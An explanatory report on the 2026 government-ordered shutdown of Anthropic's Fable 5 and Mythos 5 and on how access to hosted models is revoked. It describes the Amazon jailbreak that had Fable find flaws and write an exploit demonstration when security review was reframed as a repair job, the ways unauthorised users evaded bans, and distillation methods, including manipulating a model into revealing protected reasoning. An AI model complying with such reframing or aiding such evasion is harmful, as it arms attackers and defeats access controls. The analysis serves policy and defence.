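Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Relations between Anthropic and officials were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

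That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

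The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic left the models running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

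The shutdown therefore took about 4 hours and 40 minutes from the letter, or nine hours from the 1 p.m. call. That is well within the 12 hours that the Future of Life Institute's survey allowed for a worldwide rollback. Anthropic may have spent much of the time deciding what to do, so the technical work could have been much faster. Its public statements don't give the time of the last successful request on each cloud platform, which would better measure how quickly access can be cut off.

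### Why did everyone lose access?

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, but did not restrict American users. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it switched the models off for everyone.

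Checking users' nationalities would have been difficult even with more time, because an API key doesn't show them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that foreign staff and contractors can reach a model indirectly, through a coding tool or automated workflow that sends it requests. Even if Anthropic had checked the identity of every account holder, it might still not have known who was behind the requests.

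Cutting off a single known organisation is much easier. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly ended a global telecoms company's access to Mythos some weeks earlier, when the government asked.

The partial return on 26 June also relied on known organisations. Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named entities and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. But Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were, whereas it described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The new rule also based access on a list, which Anthropic could check, unlike users'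 nationality.

A developer that wants to cut off only some users in an emergency has to guess which facts about them will matter and collect those facts beforehand. Even if Anthropic had prepared to block a country or an industry, it might still have been unable to carry out this order.

### What had the Amazon researchers found?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable on open-source code with published flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary repair job. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

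A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, and an attacker could use what the model finds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

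Anthropic said the refusal that the researchers had bypassed was part of a deliberate "safety margin". Fable's safety classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets past some of these extra blocks without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence of how far the technique could go. Published and planted flaws are a poor test of a model whose special strength is finding obscure ones. A better test, which Anthropic's account doesn't describe, would check whether the technique lets Fable find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't.

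### What reasons did the government give?

Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a copy seen by Bloomberg and described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Neither had been used this way before. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

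One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats, because those models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the strongest case for the order. As paraphrased in The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model*, he argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the wrong people get access to Mythos's abilities. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. A bypass of Haiku 4.5 can only reveal what Haiku can do, but a bypass of Fable that reveals little today might lead to one that reveals much more. However, the same worry would apply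 to any minor jailbreak of any Mythos-class model, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that assesses models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

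CAISI's reported view makes the order harder to understand. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. But they may have reached that view only after 12 June, and strong safeguards might still not be enough for a model this capable. Anthropic's statement is also a summary of their opinion, not a published evaluation.

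Four members of Congress from both parties had asked for the evidence on 18 June. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria had to be met for the restrictions to end. Kessler testified a month later but, as S&P Global reports it, answered none of these questions in any detail.

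The jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because the cybersecurity safeguards had already been lifted for its users. The dispute over the Korean company and the growing list of partners explains its inclusion better. Lutnick's later letters are consistent with this. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter as saying the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled product reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

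### How did outside experts react?

Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic about the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, as Kahn reported in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic, however, says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and that Fable's safeguards remove the advantage.

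Moussouris noted that her colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's report. The letter therefore shows what many defenders thought of losing the model, but is weak evidence about the technique. Her own review is stronger evidence, although Anthropic chose her to do it. She argued that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. He didn't endorse the controls, and pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had mostly failed. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether officials were attacking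 Anthropic in particular or were just extreme national security hawks.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that no developer can currently meet that standard, and that insisting on it might rule out useful frontier models. He favours layers of protection that make misuse harder. The government eventually accepted guardrails that fell short of the original standard.

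### The new classifier and the return of Fable

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Mythos 5 came back for the listed organisations ten days later. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after about two and a half weeks offline, and on the cloud partners' platforms soon afterwards.

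During the talks, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable had become more restrictive about code. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback, but its size is hard to judge because Anthropic hasn't published the number of extra refusals.

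Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the flaws in Amazon's report and produce the same exploit demonstration. For those flaws, the repair may have had more effect on which model answers than on what an attacker can learn. The repair would matter much more if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that Opus 4.8 could not find.

Besides offering the classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols and standards. Outsiders can't tell whether the better classifier or the promises did more to end the order.

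*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in independent testing, while those of two rival models were each broken for under $300.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about whether a jailbreak was serious without agreeing on how to measure it. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

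Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

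If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

As an illustration, the table applies the scale to the Amazon technique under two assumptions. The ratings are not Anthropic's or the government's.

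| Criterion | If weaker models can do everything the technique allows | If it also uncovers flaws that weaker models can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Medium: many possible flaws, but mainly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Medium: easy to prompt, but an attacker still has work to do |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High: an ordinary request that the press has described |
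| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

Nearly everything depends on the first row. With the scale, both sides would have known which experiment to run, though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today the gain would be zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense as a measure of the extra risk from one jailbreak, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating falls as rival models improve, even if attackers overall are becoming more dangerous.

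Adding the scores can also rank a minor jailbreak above a more serious one. If each criterion is worth up to 4 points, a well-known, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret and difficult one that gives experts severe new abilities might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Assessors could raise the second rating, but they would be relying on their own judgement in the cases where a government and a developer are most likely to disagree.

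Anthropic promised to start work immediately on mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme for anyone to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness and says that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Better reporting alone would not have prevented the June shutdown, since Amazon did tell Anthropic about its finding.

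The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The article compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The system is a step towards a common standard, but it is still an industry proposal and not a rule for when governments should act.

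### Did the shutdown prevent any harm?

No public evidence shows that the shutdown prevented harm. On 12 June Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result, and its September misuse report included no cases involving Mythos-class models. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak either. Anyone who wanted to find the flaws described in Amazon's report could have kept using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 during the shutdown.

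The shutdown could still have stopped an attacker who had privately found a better bypass. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, and any flaws they would have found in that time stayed unpatched longer. There is no public estimate of either effect.

Under its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic should still have had the records of all three days of use when it shut the model down. It may have been able to search them for other people using the same technique and check whether any had found previously unknown flaws, but its account of the episode doesn't mention such a search.

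## How do people without permission get in, and stay in?

The June shutdown cut off everyone, including anyone using Fable or Mythos without permission. To cut off only unauthorized users, a developer has to identify them. Outsiders have hidden by using a contractor's login, keys stolen from customers, and thousands of accounts under false names.

### The Discord group that used Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of outsiders started using Claude Mythos Preview. They belonged to a private Discord group that looks for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Its anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

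One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group combined this person's login with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group apparently didn't have to break into Anthropic's own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* identifies the weakness as the gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's.

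The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and not for hacking. This may have been partly to avoid losing access, since Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group chose simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access to Mythos, but the account of what it did for two weeks rests mostly on the source's word.

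Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The April reports don't establish when the group lost access, whether Anthropic had noticed the unauthorised access before Bloomberg asked, or what the logs recorded.

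The case suggests that monitoring for dangerous requests isn't enough, because a safety classifier isn't designed to flag someone who is building a website. Anthropic could also have checked the accounts using Mythos against a list of approved users. Only about 50 organisations had approval at the time, so a single request from outside them should have raised an alarm. That check would have failed if the contractor was itself approved to test Mythos. Anthropic would then have needed to spot an unfamiliar device, or several people sharing one login.

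David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each of 5,000 people had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be over 99%. But the outsiders reportedly got in through Anthropic's own contractor, so giving fewer partners access might not have prevented this leak.

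Lindner also concluded that China must already have had the model. The worry is reasonable, since a spy agency has more resources than a group of hobbyists, but he offered no direct evidence. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) argued that either Mythos was dangerous and the leak was a colossal failure, or the leak was minor and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The lack of known harm doesn't show which is true, because a dangerous model may do little damage if the people using it only want to try it out.

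### Stolen and forgotten keys

An API key works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a model under a customer's name. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that some members built tools, others adapted and sold them, and the buyers made forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

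Microsoft cancelled the group's access when it discovered the operation, but cancelling keys doesn't stop people from supplying new ones, so Microsoft also sued the suppliers. A court let it seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft reported that the seizure disrupted the group and led some members to blame each other, but it didn't publish figures showing whether misuse fell.

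Thieves can find many exposed keys online. The security firm GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted about 29 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public code on the website GitHub during 2025. About 1.3 million were for AI services, 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian also rechecked secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. That figure covers secrets of every kind, so the share for AI keys alone could be quite different. Some AI developers cancel exposed keys themselves. Anthropic, for example, deactivates Claude keys that GitHub's scanner finds in public code, but this doesn't help with keys posted in private chats.

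A leaked key can also give access to models that the developer hasn't released. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in public code. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to be unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). GitGuardian detected the leak and warned only the employee, on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April.

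### The artists who opened Sora to everyone

Invited users sometimes let others in on purpose. In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video generator. On 26 November some of them published a web page that let anyone make videos using the testers' access. In an open letter they complained that OpenAI was using artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and that testers needed its approval before sharing their videos. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary.

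The page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then paused early access for all the testers, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. It released Sora to paying customers two weeks later.

OpenAI could react much faster than Anthropic did with Mythos because the artists wanted publicity, whereas the Discord group had good reason to keep quiet. Stricter identity checks wouldn't have helped, since OpenAI had chosen the testers itself. Threatening to remove rule-breakers from the programme wouldn't have deterred people who were protesting against it. A limit on how many videos each tester could make would have reduced the damage, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed to predict who would rebel.

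### Resellers and networks of false accounts

Unauthorised resellers open accounts under false pretences and sell access to people the developer would turn away. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these resellers have a ready market there. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' requests together, which made the suspicious ones harder to pick out. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic bans.

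Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers for training their own models. It said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most, and had built tools to detect accounts that act together.

Two months later a larger campaign began. Anthropic blamed it on the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the campaign made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The new defences didn't stop large networks, although the campaign might have been larger without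 them.

If all 25,000 accounts had lasted the full 45 days, each would have averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could make more. A daily limit low enough to hinder the network would therefore have hindered many honest customers too.

### Why bans alone may achieve little

Suppose someone uses one account at a time and makes r requests a day. The developer bans each account after L days, and the user needs g days to replace it. Each cycle lasts L + g days and yields rL requests, so the average number of requests a day is:

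rL / (L + g)

If a user makes 100 requests a day (r = 100), is banned after seven days and replaces the account within six hours (g = 0.25), they still average about 97 requests a day, only 3% fewer than without bans. If the developer bans each account after six hours instead, the average falls to 50.

The table shows the average for other combinations.

| Time until the ban | Replacement takes 6 hours | Replacement takes 1 day | Replacement takes 7 days |
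|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 97 | 88 | 50 |
| 1 day | 80 | 50 | 13 |
| 6 hours | 50 | 20 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 14 | 4 | 0.6 |

Halving the time until a ban helps exactly as much as doubling the time needed to replace an account, because only the ratio of the two matters. A developer that already bans accounts within hours may gain more by making new accounts harder to get than by banning faster.

A network with spare accounts can switch immediately, which makes g zero. Faster bans then don't reduce its 100 requests a day, but they do raise its costs. A $5 account that lasts a week adds 0.7 cents to the price of each request, and one that lasts six hours adds 20 cents. For 28.8 million requests, the accounts would cost about $200,000 in the first case and $5.8 million in the second.

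That might discourage a company that needs millions of answers, but not someone who wants one dangerous answer, because even an account that lasts six hours allows 25 attempts.

### Linking accounts

The developer can do much better if banning one account leads it to the others. Suppose a network runs 20,000 accounts, and the developer catches each at a random time, after seven days on average. It will catch the first after about 30 seconds. If it could identify the rest from that one, the whole network would last less than a minute.

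Real links between accounts are less reliable. Anthropic noticed that accounts used by DeepSeek, one of the three companies, shared payment methods and sent similar requests in a coordinated rhythm. Another company, Moonshot, used several kinds of account, which made the connection harder to see. Anthropic eventually counted the accounts in the Alibaba campaign, so it must have linked them somehow. The news reports don't give the number it banned during the campaign.

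Honest users may also share a network or a payment card. Students may connect through one university network, and a small firm may pay for several accounts with the same card. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 10,000 honest ones. If the developer banned them all, almost a third of the banned accounts would be honest, so it should seek more evidence before banning most of them.

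Payment records and connection data can reveal many links between accounts without anyone reading a conversation, but they still show who works with whom and from where. Comparing the requests themselves is more intrusive. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leave the logs with the customer, should reduce that intrusion for businesses. However, a fraudulent network spread over many small accounts would be easier to detect with all the traffic in one place.

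### Identity checks

Identity checks make accounts slower and more expensive to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API, and let each government ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone with a single ID whose account lasted a week would average about 8 requests a day in the example, compared with 97. But a reseller can pay other people to use their IDs, so the effect depends on how many people will agree and how much they charge. OpenAI hasn't published a before-and-after comparison that would show the effect.

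These checks also establish only who opened the account. Storm-2139 used keys belonging to real customers, and the Discord group used a real contractor's login. A developer could repeat the check during use, for example by asking for a face scan before a sensitive session, but automated software can't complete a face scan.

The identity documents customers submit are themselves worth stealing. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that intruders at one of its customer service vendors might have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. A developer can cancel a leaked API key in seconds but has no way to undo the leak of a customer's face or date of birth. It can limit the damage by deleting the images after checking them and keeping only the result, though this makes later investigations harder.

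Some legitimate users can't pass identity checks. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official ID. Others live in countries that the developer doesn't serve, or have good reasons to stay anonymous, as a journalist investigating their own government might. It therefore makes sense to ask for more proof for more dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does with the tiers of its Cyber Verification Program.

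### Keys that expire

Short-lived credentials are the most direct remedy for forgotten keys. Under a seven-day limit, like the one in the programme's Defense Access tier, the xAI key would have expired more than seven weeks before GitGuardian found it still working. The same limit would make most of the old secrets GitGuardian counted useless.

Making keys expire after an hour wouldn't stop a quick thief. The security firm Entro deliberately exposed keys for Amazon's cloud service and found that attackers tried them after 17 minutes on average. An attacker that fast would have about 43 minutes to use a one-hour key. The customer's software would also have to fetch a new key every hour, and a thief who has broken into that software can collect each one. A contractor who lets friends use a valid login can also renew it each time it expires.

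*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) recommends giving contractors access only when a task requires it, logging what they do and regularly checking whether they still need it. The article gives no evidence of how well these measures work for AI models. They still fit the Mythos case better than faster expiry does, because an evaluator with access only to the models assigned for that week's work would have had much less to share.

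Stricter rules on who gets access would have done little to prevent misuse of the contractor's login, and the existing rules already excluded important defenders. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the outsiders were using the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had access.

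## Can distillation preserve a capability after access ends?

Anyone who uses a hosted model can save its answers. With enough answers, they can train another model to do some of the same things and keep using it after they lose access to the original. This is called distillation. The hosted model is the teacher, and the new model is the student.

Developers routinely distil their own models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, they do this to make smaller or more specialised versions, and OpenAI and others offer customers tools for it. Distillation undermines revocable access when outsiders do it without permission and gain an ability that the developer meant to control.

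### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If z_i is the teacher's raw score for token i, those probabilities are:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

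The temperature T is usually above 1, which makes unlikely tokens count for more. Let q_i be the student's probability for the same token at the same temperature. Training then tries to make this loss as small as possible:

λT² Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i) − (1 − λ) log s_c

The first term is zero when the student and teacher agree exactly. The second rewards the student for giving the correct token, c, a high probability s_c at the normal temperature of 1. The weight λ balances the two terms, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

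A teacher model's probabilities give a student model much more information than a single answer does. After "the soup was too", a teacher might give "hot" 60%, "salty" 25% and "bicycle" almost nothing. A student that sees only "hot" doesn't learn how likely the other words were.

Customers of an API normally get only the text, but they can train the student on that directly. The loss is then:

−Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

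Here x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. With enough answers to the same prompt, the student would still learn the teacher's probabilities, because "hot" would turn up about 60% of the time. Hiding the probabilities therefore means the student needs more answers, but it doesn't prevent distillation.

A customer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and the student learns from the scores through reinforcement learning. This trains the student on its own mistakes and needs very little text from the teacher, since a score is only a few tokens long.

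Distillers particularly want the chain of thought, because it shows how the teacher model reached its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the full version from customers, giving them a summary or an encrypted form of the reasoning instead. Much of the contest in 2026 was over whether outsiders could still obtain the full reasoning.

### What a ban can't take back

Training on saved answers needs only the distiller's own computers, so revoking access doesn't stop it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported catching MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, while the company was still collecting answers and before it had released the model it was training. A developer could hardly hope to catch distillation much earlier, but banning the accounts could only stop MiniMax from collecting more answers.

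Saved answers can also be sold. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through apps or routing services that logged what they wrote. SenseTime didn't collect these transcripts through an account of its own, so there was no SenseTime account to ban over them. And if a company publishes a student model's weights, anyone can download them.

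In one exception, revocation also affects data that is already on someone else's computer. Anthropic gives API customers Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with their next message so that Claude can continue from where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on several recent models, only the account that created a block or an account linked to it can use the block. When Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller should therefore lose the use of any saved blocks whose contents it hasn't yet got Claude to reveal.

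A student model can also end up less safe than its teacher. Anthropic's safety classifiers run separately from Claude, so training a student on Claude's answers doesn't copy the classifiers. And a distiller can leave Claude's refusals out of the training data.

### What the developers reported

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts it reported in February, or about 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have gained more than one would expect from its smaller number, since it used Claude for grading and for writing out the reasoning behind finished answers.

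When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a developer can't assume distillers will need a few weeks to notice a new release.

Much larger campaigns followed. Anthropic's September report gives totals for five companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
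|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning and judge answers |
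| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude |

The Alibaba total is more than five times the figure in Anthropic's earlier accusation, though it covers a longer period. At the peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A busy coding agent could make that many in a day, though a person could hardly type them.

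Moonshot's method was harder to spot. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. It spread them over 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. The requests were real people's questions about their own work, so they lacked the repetition that reveals scripted requests.

OpenAI described a similar problem in September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to 1 July and saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July,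 when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign.

Four prompts per user is far too few for any per-account limit to catch, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across accounts. The campaign lasted about four weeks. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, which it has since fixed.

### How good is the evidence?

The developers have direct records of the accounts, the requests and the answers. The published evidence is weaker on who was behind the accounts, and weaker still on whether the answers were used to train a particular model and improved it.

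Anthropic says it identified the companies in February with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's product plans. This is the right sort of evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has not published the underlying data. OpenAI disclosed less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, citing security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but Johnson's article included no reply.

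Anthropic could sometimes see what distillers did with Claude's answers, because they also used Claude for the rest of the work. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. This makes the claim that distillers trained models on the answers more believable than traffic alone would.

In a joint advisory on distillation published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than the companies and accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

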